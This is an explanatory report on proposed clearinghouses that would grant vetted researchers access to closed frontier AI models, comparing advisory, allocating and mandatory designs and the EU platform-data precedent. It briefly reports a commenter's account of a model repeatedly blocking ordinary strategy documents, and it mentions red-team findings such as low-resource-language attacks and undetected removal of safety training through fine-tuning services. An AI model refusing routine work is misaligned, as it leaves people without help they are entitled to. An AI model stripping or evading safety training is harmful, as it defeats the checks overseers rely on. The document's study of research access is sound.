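# Clearinghouses for researcher access to frontier AI models: national and international proposals

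## What a clearinghouse for model access is, and the problem it answers

A clearinghouse for model access is a proposed body that would receive access to powerful AI models from several of the companies that train them, and grant it to researchers it has vetted. No body with general powers of this kind seems to exist yet. What does exist is a handful of proposals, plus partial schemes that developers and governments run for their own purposes. (In the United States the word has a second current use: the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse coordinates software vulnerabilities, which is a different job.)

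Suppose a university team wants to find out how much a commercial model could help someone plan a cyberattack. The team sends its test questions to the public version and gets refusals for most of them. The team learns little from this about what the model can do. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that outsiders have trouble telling whether a separate moderation filter caught the question, the model declined, or the user interface cut the answer short. The team needs a version with its filters off, which only the company that built the model can supply, and that company may not welcome the results. If it says no or never replies, the team has nobody else to ask. If the team instead keeps sending harmful requests to the public version, its account will look to the company much like an attacker's.

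### Models, depths of access and timing

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that the London defence institute RUSI published with support from Google, uses "frontier models" to mean general-purpose models, typically large language models, at the cutting edge of capability. Which models count as frontier changes as newer models overtake older ones. The access problem arises with closed models, whose developers (the companies that trained them) keep the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, to themselves. Outsiders use these models through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text and receive the reply.

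Structured access is the general name for arrangements like this. Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, defines it as letting people use and study an AI system only within a structure that prevents leaks and misuse. His example is GPT-3, which OpenAI let researchers query while keeping the model in its own possession. A developer can withdraw this access if problems arise, but cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, consider this one of the dangers of careless access decisions. They also worry that restricting access too tightly could delay safety research and leave a few organisations with most of the say over advanced AI.

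How much a researcher can see varies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three depths:

- Black-box access lets the researcher put questions to the model and read what comes out, sometimes including its written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities, which record how likely the model rated each possible next piece of text.
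- White-box access opens the whole system, including the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) and the ability to retrain the model on new material.

The depth of access is separate from whether the filters are on. The university team in the example is asking only for black-box access, since it wants to send questions and read answers. But it also needs a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse, with the surrounding classifiers disabled. Ordinary customers cannot buy this. A request for technically shallow access can therefore be one of the more sensitive requests a developer could grant.

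Timing also matters. Pre-release access lets outsiders examine a model while the developer can still delay or change its launch. Charnock and colleagues found that the time outsiders get ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Who is asking, and why

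A vetted researcher is a person or team outside the developer whose identity, competence and project someone has checked and approved. Outsiders have different purposes, and a clearinghouse would serve some better than others.

An independent researcher chooses the research question and answers to a university or a funder. A developer invites or hires a contracted evaluator to test its model, usually under strict confidentiality. An auditor checks whether a system meets a standard or matches a claim made about it, and reports the result. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) likewise lists third-party audits, evaluations by government institutes and independent academic research as separate reasons for outside access.

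Researchers in this field define "third party" differently. Hurel and colleagues use "third-party evaluation" for any assessment by an organisation other than the developer. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, reserve "third party" for work that is fully independent of the developer, and call work that the developer authorises and facilitates "second party". The stricter usage is more helpful here because a clearinghouse is mainly for people who have no route to model access, and contracted evaluators already have one.

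Longpre and colleagues list weaknesses that outside researchers found in released models, including attacks that use languages with little training text and ways to remove a model's safety training, undetected, through the developer's own retraining service. The list supports independent research in general, but it supports a clearinghouse less strongly because researchers did much of this work on systems already open to the public.

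### A chain of four steps

In a clearinghouse, the developer first provides access to its model, normally through an interface rather than by handing over the weights. The clearinghouse then checks who the applicants are, whether they can do the work and keep sensitive material safe, and whether the project justifies the access they want. The researcher does the work within the limits of the access granted. Finally, someone reviews the results, for instance so that the developer can fix a weakness before it becomes public, and the researcher publishes them.

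A clearinghouse changes who vets the university team. The team still applies for access, and the model still runs on machines the developer controls, but the reviewer does not work for the company that the findings might embarrass.

Shevlane suggested that OpenAI might delegate decisions about permitted uses of GPT-3 to a trusted and neutral third party, though he had commercial applications in mind, not research proposals. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applied the idea to research, proposing a multistakeholder governance body that would mediate researchers' access and could decide how deep it should go. The proposal responded to the problem of "independence by permissions", in which academics may do honest, high-quality work but the developer still sets its direction by deciding what they can access. With the newest models, researchers may not even know which permissions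 to request.

Harrington and Vermeulen give the body a fairly broad role. It could help select researchers for work before and after a model's release, distribute subsidised API credit, and authorise access to internal data and documents as well as to models. They leave the rules on confidentiality and publication to a later consultation. This is a gap, because a developer that could no longer choose who gets access could regain much of its control by restricting what researchers disclose or publish.

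### What researchers ran into in 2024

The same two authors, who work at the consultancy AWO, give the fullest account of the problem. With support from the Mozilla Foundation, they examined six developers: OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection. They used public documents and interviews with researchers, did most of the work in March and April 2024, and updated parts of it that August.

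Developers chose which researchers got access. Most application processes asked for a research plan and a personal profile, which is reasonable screening but also let companies reject projects that did not suit them. OpenAI and Cohere published their preferred topics, and Harrington and Vermeulen suspect that such lists influence what people propose. Anthropic donated model access for ten researchers through the National AI Research Resource pilot, a US public scheme that shares out computing resources, but it limited that access to climate-related projects and excluded research on its own model, Claude. Anthropic ran a separate programme for safety research, with $1,000 of credit. Participants were still bound by the usage policy and could not retrain the model, so our university team would not have got what it needed.

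The selection process was also opaque. OpenAI took four to six weeks to review an application and did not reply to applicants it rejected. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees improved one's chances. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, and nobody seems to have checked it against admission records. It is consistent, though, with a comment on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026. The commenter recalled that around 2023 outsiders could get the base version of GPT-4 by sending a Slack message, an option open only to people who knew whom to message.

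Researchers also risked having their accounts suspended. All six developers banned the production of harmful content, which safety tests produce on purpose. Midjourney closed several paid accounts, without refunds, that belonged to researchers checking whether its image generator would reproduce copyrighted material. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had also suspended researchers' accounts, and few of the six developers had an adequate appeals process. Harrington and Vermeulen add that enforcement rates seemed quite low overall. The fear of suspension probably did more damage than the suspensions themselves. Researchers waited to see what others could do without being suspended, and some had reason to pick milder topics, such as text instead of disturbing images.

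The fourth complaint was that model versions were unstable. If a developer changes a model or one of its filters without saying so, researchers who repeat an experiment and get a different result cannot tell why. The filters could change results considerably. For example, OpenAI's DALL-E and Google's Gemini image generators at one time added words to users' prompts to make pictures of people more diverse. Google offered stable versions of Gemini and published their retirement dates, but most other developers fell short of this.

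GovAI's *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, which draws on a review of published papers and interviews with researchers, found that access considerably influences which research agenda people choose. A count of rejected applications would therefore miss the projects that nobody proposed. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, described developers' procedures for deciding access as ad hoc, opaque and short of empirical support.

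Developers' programmes have grown since then. Participants in the *Model access for third-parties* discussion note that outside organisations can apply for cybersecurity access through schemes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards before the model's release.

### The case against a new body

Developers have serious reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders access to their models. Hurel and colleagues, who consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier developers, describe companies that restrict access because they fear intellectual property theft, tampering with their models and exploitation by state-backed attackers. Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider with access to log-probabilities can work out details of a model's size and architecture. A dishonest evaluator could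 also use a helpful-only model in an actual cyberattack. Companies also bear the cost of having staff set up safeguards and supervise outside researchers, and the employees who know how to do this may have no time for it.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage all this with controlled interfaces, activity logs, accounts that expire automatically, confidentiality agreements and a dedicated liaison. They borrow many of these measures from other industries where auditors routinely handle secrets, so their answer is plausible but rests on analogy rather than a trial on frontier models. They also warn that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. That risk seems greater for a clearinghouse, which would deal with several developers by design. Its credentials would also be a tempting target for thieves. But a clearinghouse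 may cost less overall, since one vetting office could spare each developer from running its own.

Others doubt that the problem calls for a new institution. *Model access for third-parties* argues that outside safety groups should have the same models as the developers' own staff, and predicts that this will not happen by default. Its author is not worried about safeguards, however, having heard no complaints from outside researchers, and expects identity checks on users to solve any problem that does arise. Several commenters disagreed. One said that cybersecurity safeguards had recently been a huge issue for their research, and another that a new Anthropic model, Fable, kept blocking ordinary strategy documents. A third knew of no scheme for lifting the restrictions on AI research and development comparable to the cybersecurity ones. These are a few people's reports from a short period,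 but they suggest that direct programmes work only where a developer has decided to build one, so a researcher with an unfashionable question is in the same position as the university team was at the start. The piece is also mainly about using models to get work done, and a team that wants to study a model needs rather different things from it.

The advocates' own recommendations invite a narrower objection, which is that developers could fix much of what went wrong in 2024 without a clearinghouse. They could label versions properly, hear appeals from suspended researchers and promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith, all of which Harrington and Vermeulen recommend to industry. Harrington and Vermeulen argue for an independent body because a developer that selects research proposals has to judge some that might harm its own interests. But even a neutral clearinghouse can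 only pass on what developers agree to supply. In 2023 the UK's institute secured voluntary agreements to test models before deployment, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta still released new ones without giving it access first. The institute went on to assess 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, but the early reluctance persuaded Harrington and Vermeulen that voluntary supply might fail and that a law might have to require it.

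## Deciding the mandate: advise, allocate or order

Whoever sets up a clearinghouse has to decide early on what happens when a developer refuses a research team access. The clearinghouse could advise, recommending projects and leaving the decision to developers. It could allocate access that developers have already agreed to contribute. Or it could order developers to open their models to teams they would have turned away.

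Most applications will not test these powers, since developers and researchers often want to know the same things. A harder case would be political scientists who want to measure how well an unreleased model changes people's minds about how to vote. The developer would rather nobody studied this, because a high score would bring bad publicity just before a launch.

The main proposals come from three publications. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) proposed an advisory review board in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*. In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, a post the research group GovAI published at about the same time, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane proposed that a public computing scheme host models and allocate access to them. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended an independent access programme, with a voluntary version that would allocate access and a mandatory version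 that could order it.

| Proposal | Who applies | Who reviews | Who has the last word | What researchers receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review board (Liang and colleagues) | Researchers answering a developer's call | At least three board members, including the developer | The developer | Anything from test results to weights, code or computing credit |
| Public host (Anderljung and colleagues) | Academics with a public computing budget | The host, for models with high misuse potential | The developer on contributing a model, the host on who uses it | An API that also allows retraining and some study of internals |
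| Independent programme, voluntary (Harrington and Vermeulen) | Outside researchers, before or after release | The independent body | The developer on joining, the body on who gets access | Credits, deeper model access, internal data and documents |
| Independent programme, mandatory (Harrington and Vermeulen) | Researchers whom the scheme authorises | A regulator, with expert advisers | The regulator, unless a listed ground for refusal applies | The same as in the voluntary form |

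### A board that advises

Under Liang and colleagues' plan, the developer first publishes a call that names the models on offer and the research it considers most important. A researcher responds with a two- or three-page proposal that describes the project's aims, the access and computing budget it needs, and the harm it might do. Early results on smaller models strengthen the proposal. Reviewers from the board judge its scientific merit, importance and ethics statement, and they can question the researcher or negotiate a different form of access. The board's chairs then recommend approval, rejection or deferral, and the developer makes the final decision.

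Liang and colleagues expected the board's norms to grow out of individual decisions rather than general rules written at the start, because people can weigh a concrete case more easily than "openness" in the abstract. Each decision would concern one researcher, one purpose, one model and one form of access. They also wanted the board to have a mixed membership, because the public would not trust it if developers dominated, but it might achieve little without them.

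Our political scientists may never reach the review stage. The developer's call lists the available models, and a company has no reason to list one it wants to keep from them. Even if the model is listed and the reviewers like the study, the developer can reject or defer it, and the plan doesn't limit how long a deferral can last. Liang and colleagues thought discussion among reviewers would sometimes change a developer's mind. That seems plausible if the developer has misjudged a risk, but less so if it has understood the study.

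The team would gain publicity, since the wider community could see that the developer had gone against the board's advice. But Liang and colleagues allow exceptions to transparency where there are compelling reasons for confidentiality, and leave open whether proposals, reviews and decisions should be public. A company that has not yet announced a model has a fairly good case for confidentiality. Publicity, the board's only sanction, could therefore be unavailable for unreleased models, which are the ones researchers have most trouble accessing.

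*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a body that would rely on publicity in the same way, though it would have nothing to do with model access. It would read AI organisations' answers about who controls them and judge whether the answers hold up. It could not stop an organisation from going ahead without an answer, but could make it visible that the organisation had done so. Under the draft terms, the body would be dissolved if no laboratory or fund had taken part after two years. A review board could use a similar clause, because it too would depend on developers taking part.

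### A body that allocates

Anderljung and colleagues proposed that the US National AI Research Resource, then still being planned, build a single interface through which academics could reach both models on its own machines and models that developers preferred to keep on theirs. Researchers could spend their public computing budget on either. Most models would be easy to use, but anyone wanting a model with high misuse potential would have to apply, and the host could limit the questions they asked or the changes they made to the model. Staff would also watch for suspicious activity, such as someone generating large amounts of political content. A persuasion study would look the same, so the team would need to clear its plans with the host first.

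Early estimates suggested that paying for researchers' access would cost little. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had cost about $24, which they rounded up to $100. The estimate assumed 10,000 prompts and 10,000 replies of some 20 tokens (word fragments) each, at six cents per thousand tokens. Giving five times the rounded amount, or $500, to each of roughly 19,000 US doctoral students in AI would cost $9.5 million, about as much as training one large model of the time. But these figures reflect early prices and a simple kind of experiment. By 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that thorough outside research could be expensive enough to exclude people, so they wanted an independent body to grant credits as well as permission.

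Getting the models is harder, and Anderljung and colleagues admit that private companies may be especially difficult to persuade. They hope some will contribute to advance science, have outsiders find faults, improve their reputation or get paid. They suggest starting with academics' own models to show that the system works, and mention requiring contributions only for high-stakes government models.

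The record since then is mixed. At the 2023 DEF CON security conference, OpenAI, Google, Cohere and Anthropic donated access to their models for a public testing event, through interfaces with high usage limits and without the usual moderation. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, 2,244 people took part, on secure laptops. So rival developers will supply a common pool under some conditions, but this was a single event limited to a short list of subjects.

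The National AI Research Resource eventually opened as a pilot. Researchers applied to a public agency, the National Science Foundation, but the developers who donated to the pilot had already limited the research their donations could support. OpenAI offered up to $1.25 million in credits, of which $1 million was for work on safety, evaluations and societal impacts and the rest for applied research at historically Black colleges and universities. Microsoft gave $20 million in cloud credits, along with access to models such as GPT-4, for work on trustworthy AI. Anthropic, as the previous section described, ruled out research on its own model.

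Harrington and Vermeulen's voluntary programme is meant to prevent this kind of control. They would place it in an existing public body or in one funded by industry. They cite the review board of Liang and colleagues as a model, which is odd because that board leaves the final judgement with the developer. "Voluntary" could mean that a developer is free to stay out of the scheme but bound by its decisions after joining, or that it is free to refuse each project. An allocating body needs the first arrangement, because if developers can refuse its decisions, it is only advising.

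Suppose the developer has joined on binding terms. If it has contributed the new model without restrictions on subject, the political scientists can do their study even if the company objects. If it has held the model back, or excluded persuasion from its terms, the clearinghouse can't give them access. Any dispute is then about the terms of the contribution rather than the individual project. This is an improvement if the terms are public, because the developer has to exclude a whole subject openly instead of leaving one awkward application unanswered. However, binding terms may also tempt developers to contribute only older models.

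Better technology does not by itself stop companies from refusing researchers. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes OpenMined's tools, which let outsiders examine a system while its owner keeps the sensitive parts private. The paper argues that secrecy is no longer a conclusive excuse for refusing access. But in every deployment so far, the owner had the right to approve or deny each research question. The paper suggests legislation as a backstop.

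### A body that orders

The mandatory version of Harrington and Vermeulen's programme would need a statute and a regulator. As a model for the grounds on which a developer could refuse access, they point to Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers access to data from large online platforms. A platform can reject a request only if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or the protection of confidential information. Harrington and Vermeulen do not draft a separate list for AI. They add that an independent panel could advise the regulator on applications, since it may be better placed to judge scientific merit.

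Under such a rule, the developer could not refuse the political scientists access just because it disliked their subject. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) notes that the Act's list of systemic risks includes harm to civic discourse and elections, so a similar law for AI would probably cover persuasion. The developer would have to argue confidentiality instead. Almost everything about an unreleased model is confidential, so this exception could cover nearly every case that matters unless the law treats a controlled interface and a confidentiality agreement as sufficient protection.

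The other ground for refusal, not having the data, is also hard to apply to AI models. A platform either has a set of data or does not, but a developer may have the model without having the version that the team needs, such as a helpful-only one. Legislators would have to decide whether a duty to give access includes a duty to build that version.

They would also have to say how much access is enough. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not clarify what that means in practice. A reluctant developer could satisfy a similarly vague order with a slow, heavily filtered interface. It could also stall by disputing confidentiality, because such a dispute could easily outlast the few days or weeks that outsiders get before a launch. The political scientists might win the dispute and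 still publish too late to affect the launch.

An order is nonetheless the only one of the three powers that helps these researchers if the developer has never agreed to any terms. For the larger number whose applications are merely slow, unfashionable or unlucky, allocation on binding terms would provide most of the benefit, and it can begin without legislation. Allocation is therefore the more sensible starting point, with orders reserved for developers that stay out or hold back their newest models.

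### Later proposals on the same scale

Recent proposals mostly fall at the two ends of the scale. At the weaker end, Hurel and colleagues propose a voluntary framework with common terms for depths of access, agreed practices for granting and revoking it, and a way to share information about security incidents. The framework responds to their finding in May 2026 that access decisions were still ad hoc and that no shared international standard existed. Any clearinghouse would benefit from these measures, but nobody in the framework would decide on particular applications or even advise on them.

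The US think tank Third Way wants to require an independent evaluation before any frontier model is launched. Regulators could block a release for a limited time, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get the model first. The mandate would not oblige developers to give access to researchers with questions of their own.

The US government's scheme is harder to classify. The executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give agencies up to 30 days of early access and lets those agencies help choose the "trusted partners" who see the model next. It is voluntary and creates no licensing requirement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a CNBC report, based on one unnamed source, that a new programme called Gold Eagle would let the White House approve who received new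 models. An official denied this and said that companies decide. The programme the White House announced is the cybersecurity clearinghouse mentioned earlier, according to Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026). The government finalised its framework for testing models in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders cannot check much of this.

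Even if the CNBC report was right, it describes only a power to block access that a developer wants to give, while the political scientists need a body that can require access when a developer refuses. A government could easily acquire the first power without the second, and researchers would then need the approval of both the government and the developer.

### Which models, and when

A mandate also needs limits on which models it covers. The June order uses a classified benchmark to determine which models count as "covered". There may be security reasons for that, but a classified benchmark would not work for a research scheme, because applicants have to know which models they can ask for. A clearinghouse would need a public test, and could limit itself to closed models, as Harrington and Vermeulen do.

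They also exclude some work on closed models. They argue that researchers who want to know whether a released product is safe should use the public version, because a company might supply a slightly different model through a special research interface. The clearinghouse would then have many fewer applications to handle.

Unreleased models are the most contentious part of the scope. Developers do give some outsiders early access. OpenAI gave 50 external researchers access to GPT-4 before its release, and acknowledged that its selection leaned towards English-speaking academics in the US, Canada and the UK. The testing network it set up later sought experts on persuasion and political use, among many other subjects, so not every developer avoids our team's topic. But OpenAI chose whom to invite, and a team it had not invited had no independent body to turn to.

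"Before release" is also an unreliable boundary. *Model access for third-parties* says that in late June 2026 the most powerful internal models were not available to the public at any price. It guesses that public models would trail the best internal ones by three to six months, a lag that LessWrong's *Third-party model access* (2026) calls the model access gap. This is one person's estimate, but the drafting problem exists whatever the true figure is. If researchers' rights begin a set number of weeks before launch, they never begin for a model that the developer keeps for its own use. A rule could instead take effect when the developer's own staff begin to rely on the model.

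Few academic projects fit into the weeks before a launch. The best candidates are those that are already mostly finished, such as the projects Liang and colleagues mention that only need to run the same evaluation on a more powerful model. The political scientists could develop their experiment on a released model, publish the method, and ask only to repeat the experiment on the new one.

### Which research, and for how long

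Much of the current debate leaves out independent research. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between access for governments, third-party evaluators who test safety and security, and cybersecurity defenders. A political scientist doing independent research belongs to none of these groups. A piece in Tech Policy Press argues that independent research should cover the full range of public concerns, including data privacy and information integrity, not only national security.

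It seems better to admit all public-interest research and let the depth of access depend on the risk, much as Anderljung and colleagues proposed separate treatment for models that are easy to misuse. If the body may support only "safety" research, someone must decide whether persuasion is a safety question or a political one, and a developer reluctant to give access could argue that it is political. The case for a narrower remit is mainly practical. A wider one brings more applications, and Harrington and Vermeulen concede that few people have the expertise to review them. Where places are short, reviewers could give some priority to research on safety and bias, which Liang and colleagues allow for.

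The mandate should explicitly allow researchers to study the model itself as well as use it in their work. *Model access for third-parties* proposes access for outsiders ranging from evaluators to grantmakers and people working on brain uploads, and their everyday use could take up a lot of capacity. Supplying that everyday use is also an easy way for developers to look generous, because a donation like Anthropic's would fulfil a promise of "research access".

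Some research needs company data as well as access to the model. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists what only companies can see, including logs of users' conversations, safety incident reports and internal evaluation results. Researchers can show by experiment that a model is able to change votes, but they would need usage records to find out whether people ask it to. However, Harrington and Vermeulen warn that users expect their conversations to stay private and that researchers would need to work under strict controls.

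The remaining choice is whether to approve single projects or grant standing access. The review board would consider each project separately. Harrington and Vermeulen want some researchers to have continuing access for purposes such as monitoring, a lesson they take from research on social media. The political scientists would have good reason to ask for this, because a persuasion score is more informative when compared with those of earlier models, and a new application for each model would give the developer another chance to object. However, Hurel and colleagues warn that access that lasts longer than its purpose requires makes other security threats worse, and they recommend credentials that expire automatically. The clearinghouse could meet both aims by approving a research programme for several years but issuing new credentials for each round of tests.

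## The precedent in platform data

European academics, regulators and companies spent several years designing a body much like a clearinghouse for social media data, and tested parts of it. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network, led the work and proposed that an independent body review researchers and their projects, so that platforms would not have to decide who could study them. The EU also passed a law that can compel platforms to provide data, so the case shows how both advice and binding orders work in practice.

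### Access on the platforms' terms

Before that law, researchers depended on whatever data the platforms chose to offer. *Response to the Call for Evidence for Delegated Regulation on data access* (McNally, 2023) describes companies that cut off access when it suited them and favoured particular academics. Facebook, for instance, gave the Harvard economist Raj Chetty data that he used for two major papers in *Nature*. Such arrangements can produce good research, but the company chooses who does it.

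Social Science One, a more organised voluntary scheme dating from 2018, gave academics privileged access to Facebook data. McNally notes that its "first read" clause let the platform review papers before publication and object or comment. In 2021 the *Washington Post* reported that Facebook had made a big mistake in data it gave to researchers, undermining their work. A better contract could have removed the clause, but the data error is harder to prevent because somebody outside the company has to be able to check the data.

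### A code and a body to run it

In 2021 EDMO set up a working group of twelve people from universities, civil society and technology companies, including Meta, Twitter and Google. Rebekah Tromble of George Washington University chaired it. The group first had to address privacy, because records of what people do online are usually personal data, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how companies can share them. In May 2022 it published a draft code of conduct explaining how platforms and researchers could share data lawfully. AWO, the consultancy where Harrington and Vermeulen work, helped draft the code.

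Under the code, researchers grade their own project as low, medium or high risk, based on whether users would reasonably expect this use of their data and how much it could affect their rights and freedoms. The grade determines the safeguards. A medium-risk project might use an API with limited access. Hendrix (2022), in *Working Group Publishes New Draft Code for Researcher Access to Platform Data*, reports that the riskiest projects might need a "clean room", a physical or virtual space with special protections against mishandling.

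The group also called unanimously for an independent intermediary body, which would protect researchers' independence and could reduce the legal liability of platforms that share data. The prospect of lower liability probably helps explain why Meta and Twitter both wrote letters supporting a body that would take decisions away from them.

Twitter wanted tighter rules on who could apply. The code admitted non-profit organisations with research as one of their principal aims, and Twitter worried that this would let in groups whose real purpose was advocacy. Tromble answered that the GDPR was already strict, since its special allowance covers scientific and historical research but not journalism. A clearinghouse for models would face the same argument but might not have a privacy law to settle it.

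A second working group, of sixteen people, began in 2023 to turn the idea into an organisation. Tromble chaired this one too, and its members included staff from Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. According to EDMO, they had six months to agree on the body's principles, functions, staffing, budget, legal form and location. The body might vet researchers and proposals, review platforms' data and codebooks (the documents that explain what each variable means), and mediate disputes. IDDP, the institute that Tromble directs, announced the group's report in *Core Tasks and Principles for an Independent Intermediary Body* (2023), which lists generative AI companies alongside social media platforms and search engines as sources of data. But the group had in mind data about these companies' services, not access to the models.

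In the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, several large platforms had promised to develop, fund and cooperate with an independent organisation that could vet researchers. McNally wanted this organisation to have strict governance rules and guaranteed, ring-fenced funding, because the platforms would be paying for a body that judged requests for their own data.

### What researchers can demand under Article 40

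Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to get non-public data from platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. (The EDMO code came under Article 40 of a different law, the GDPR.) The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections, or platforms' measures against those risks.

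National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators do the vetting. Researchers in the EU can apply directly to the regulator in the country where the platform is established, or to their own country's regulator, which makes an initial assessment. The regulator where the platform is established makes the final decision either way. This gives Ireland an outsized role, because its regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in September 2025.

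The law sets seven conditions. Researchers must:

- belong to a research organisation;
- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose their funding;
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential;
- show that the access and the time they want are necessary and proportionate;
- use the data only to study systemic risks or the measures against them;
- commit to publishing their results free of charge.

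If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data, the form of access, and when access starts and ends. The two grounds for refusal mentioned in the previous section, missing data and serious danger to security or confidentiality, only allow the platform to ask for changes, and the regulator decides. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure in detail, requires the regulator to consider whether the platform has substantiated its claim and whether the planned safeguards would deal with the danger. Under an introductory clause, commercial considerations don't automatically justify refusal, but they can justify stricter security.

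An AI law could borrow that rule to address the worry, raised in the previous section, that a developer could call almost everything about an unreleased model confidential. Under the EU's approach, a company's claim of confidentiality isn't final, and it mainly affects how researchers get access. The regulation lists tests of new features before launch among the data that researchers can request.

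### The pilot of 2023 and 2024

EDMO started a pilot in October 2023, before these detailed rules existed, to test its draft code and the Article 40 procedure together. According to Tromble and de Vreese's *Report on the EDMO DSA Data Access Pilot* (2024), Meta and TikTok agreed to provide data, and researchers from the Institut Mines-Télécom in France and the University of Amsterdam applied for it. Digital services regulators and data protection authorities from France, the Netherlands and Ireland took part. A French secure data centre, CASD, hosted the data, and one scholar acted as head of a mock intermediary body.

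To get everyone to take part, EDMO agreed with Meta and TikTok in advance which datasets they would provide, and the researchers had to choose questions to fit. The pilot therefore did not test what happens when a company doesn't want anyone to study a subject. Meta offered individual-level records of how people viewed and engaged with Facebook posts that linked to other websites. TikTok offered users' reports about content and the outcome of each report. Both companies replaced user identities with random codes.

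The researchers wrote one application for each dataset. The Dutch regulator received the TikTok application and the French regulator received the Meta application. Each regulator checked that the documents were complete and passed them to the head of the mock body, who asked outside experts to review data protection, ethics and scientific merit. Meanwhile, the regulators did their own reviews, focusing on the researchers' affiliation, commercial independence and funding. The mock body recommended approving both applications, and the regulators agreed and forwarded them to Ireland.

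The process then stalled because the data protection authorities had too little capacity and the Irish regulator had staff changes and other timing problems. The Irish regulator never issued even a mock request to the platforms. The researchers still got Meta's data, because Meta had arranged for CASD to release it once the mock body sent a letter confirming the favourable reviews. This was the closest the project came to a working clearinghouse, and it depended on an agreement with Meta rather than a regulator's order.

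Reviewing the applications went fairly well. The head of the mock body contacted 15 experts. Fewer than half were available, but the pilot needed only a handful, and those who took part delivered on time. Several had trouble understanding what to assess, despite extensive written guidelines, and some expected the long methods sections of a journal article. The head could answer their questions individually, which would be impossible with hundreds of applications. One national regulator gave the resulting opinions significant weight. The other did more of its own checking, and an intermediary saves less work if the regulator it advises repeats the review.

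Tromble and de Vreese conclude that an independent intermediary can significantly streamline vetting, but there is little evidence for this. The pilot covered two applications, both successful and both from researchers at well-resourced institutions, and it had no comparison group without an intermediary. Tromble had also chaired the groups that proposed the body. The report is more convincing about what went wrong, because those findings are awkward for nearly everyone involved, including EDMO.

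### Contracts, deadlines and missing data

The biggest obstacles came after the vetting, when TikTok wanted a contract directly with the researchers. Negotiations started from EDMO's model agreement but went through many rounds over who was responsible for security, what would happen after a data breach, and what researchers had to do if their analysis revealed sensitive facts about users. At least one researcher wouldn't sign, and nobody on the team received the TikTok data.

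Meta made a contract only with CASD, so the researchers could use CASD's standard agreements, some of which their institutions had already signed. They also did not have to negotiate with a company far more powerful than their universities. But Meta repeatedly refused to show anyone its contract with CASD, so the researchers could not tell whether it restricted their analysis or the export of their results.

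The researchers also had too little time. Meta first offered 30 days of access, citing its consent decree with the US Federal Trade Commission. EDMO's representatives objected, knowing that the Commission had publicly warned Meta against using the decree to obstruct good-faith research. Meta eventually acknowledged that the decree did not require a 30-day limit and extended the period to 90 days. The researchers still could not finish the limited analysis they had planned. The checks they did complete suggested that some data was missing, and nobody had agreed in advance how to handle missing data.

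The researchers also had to assess privacy risks before they knew what data they would get, which participants called a "chicken and egg dilemma". Someone who asks for users' exact ages, for example, may propose strict safeguards, then learn that the platform records broad age bands that need less protection. Tromble and de Vreese recommend that regulators approve researchers on the best information available and let them revise the safeguards later.

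The Commission's 2025 regulation deals with part of this. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, though the catalogues need not be complete. The regulator sets the period of access, and platforms can't generally impose their own deletion rules or restrict standard analytical tools. However, only the platform can start mediation, although EDMO and a group of Irish academics had asked for researchers to be able to start it.

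The regulation is also slow by design. The draft gave regulators 21 days to decide once an application was complete. EDMO thought this unrealistic and suggested 60, and the final text allows 80 working days from submission, with extensions. If the platform then objects and asks for mediation, the formal limits allow another 65 working days, for a total of 145, or 29 weeks. This total excludes the time the platform and the regulator spend on the objection itself.

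### No body, and no approvals

The intermediary body doesn't seem to have opened. Tromble and de Vreese wrote of it as a plan in December 2024, and EDMO's *Access To Data* page still describes its creation as future work. The 2025 regulation gives it no guaranteed role. A regulator "may decide to consult experts", who must be independent of both the platform and the applicants, but doesn't have to. In EDMO Ireland's *Joint submission on researcher access to platform data* (2024), Irish academics had recommended a transparent standing body of independent experts. Regulators have no duty to use the intermediary body, and platforms have made only a voluntary promise to fund it, which may help explain why nobody has set it up.

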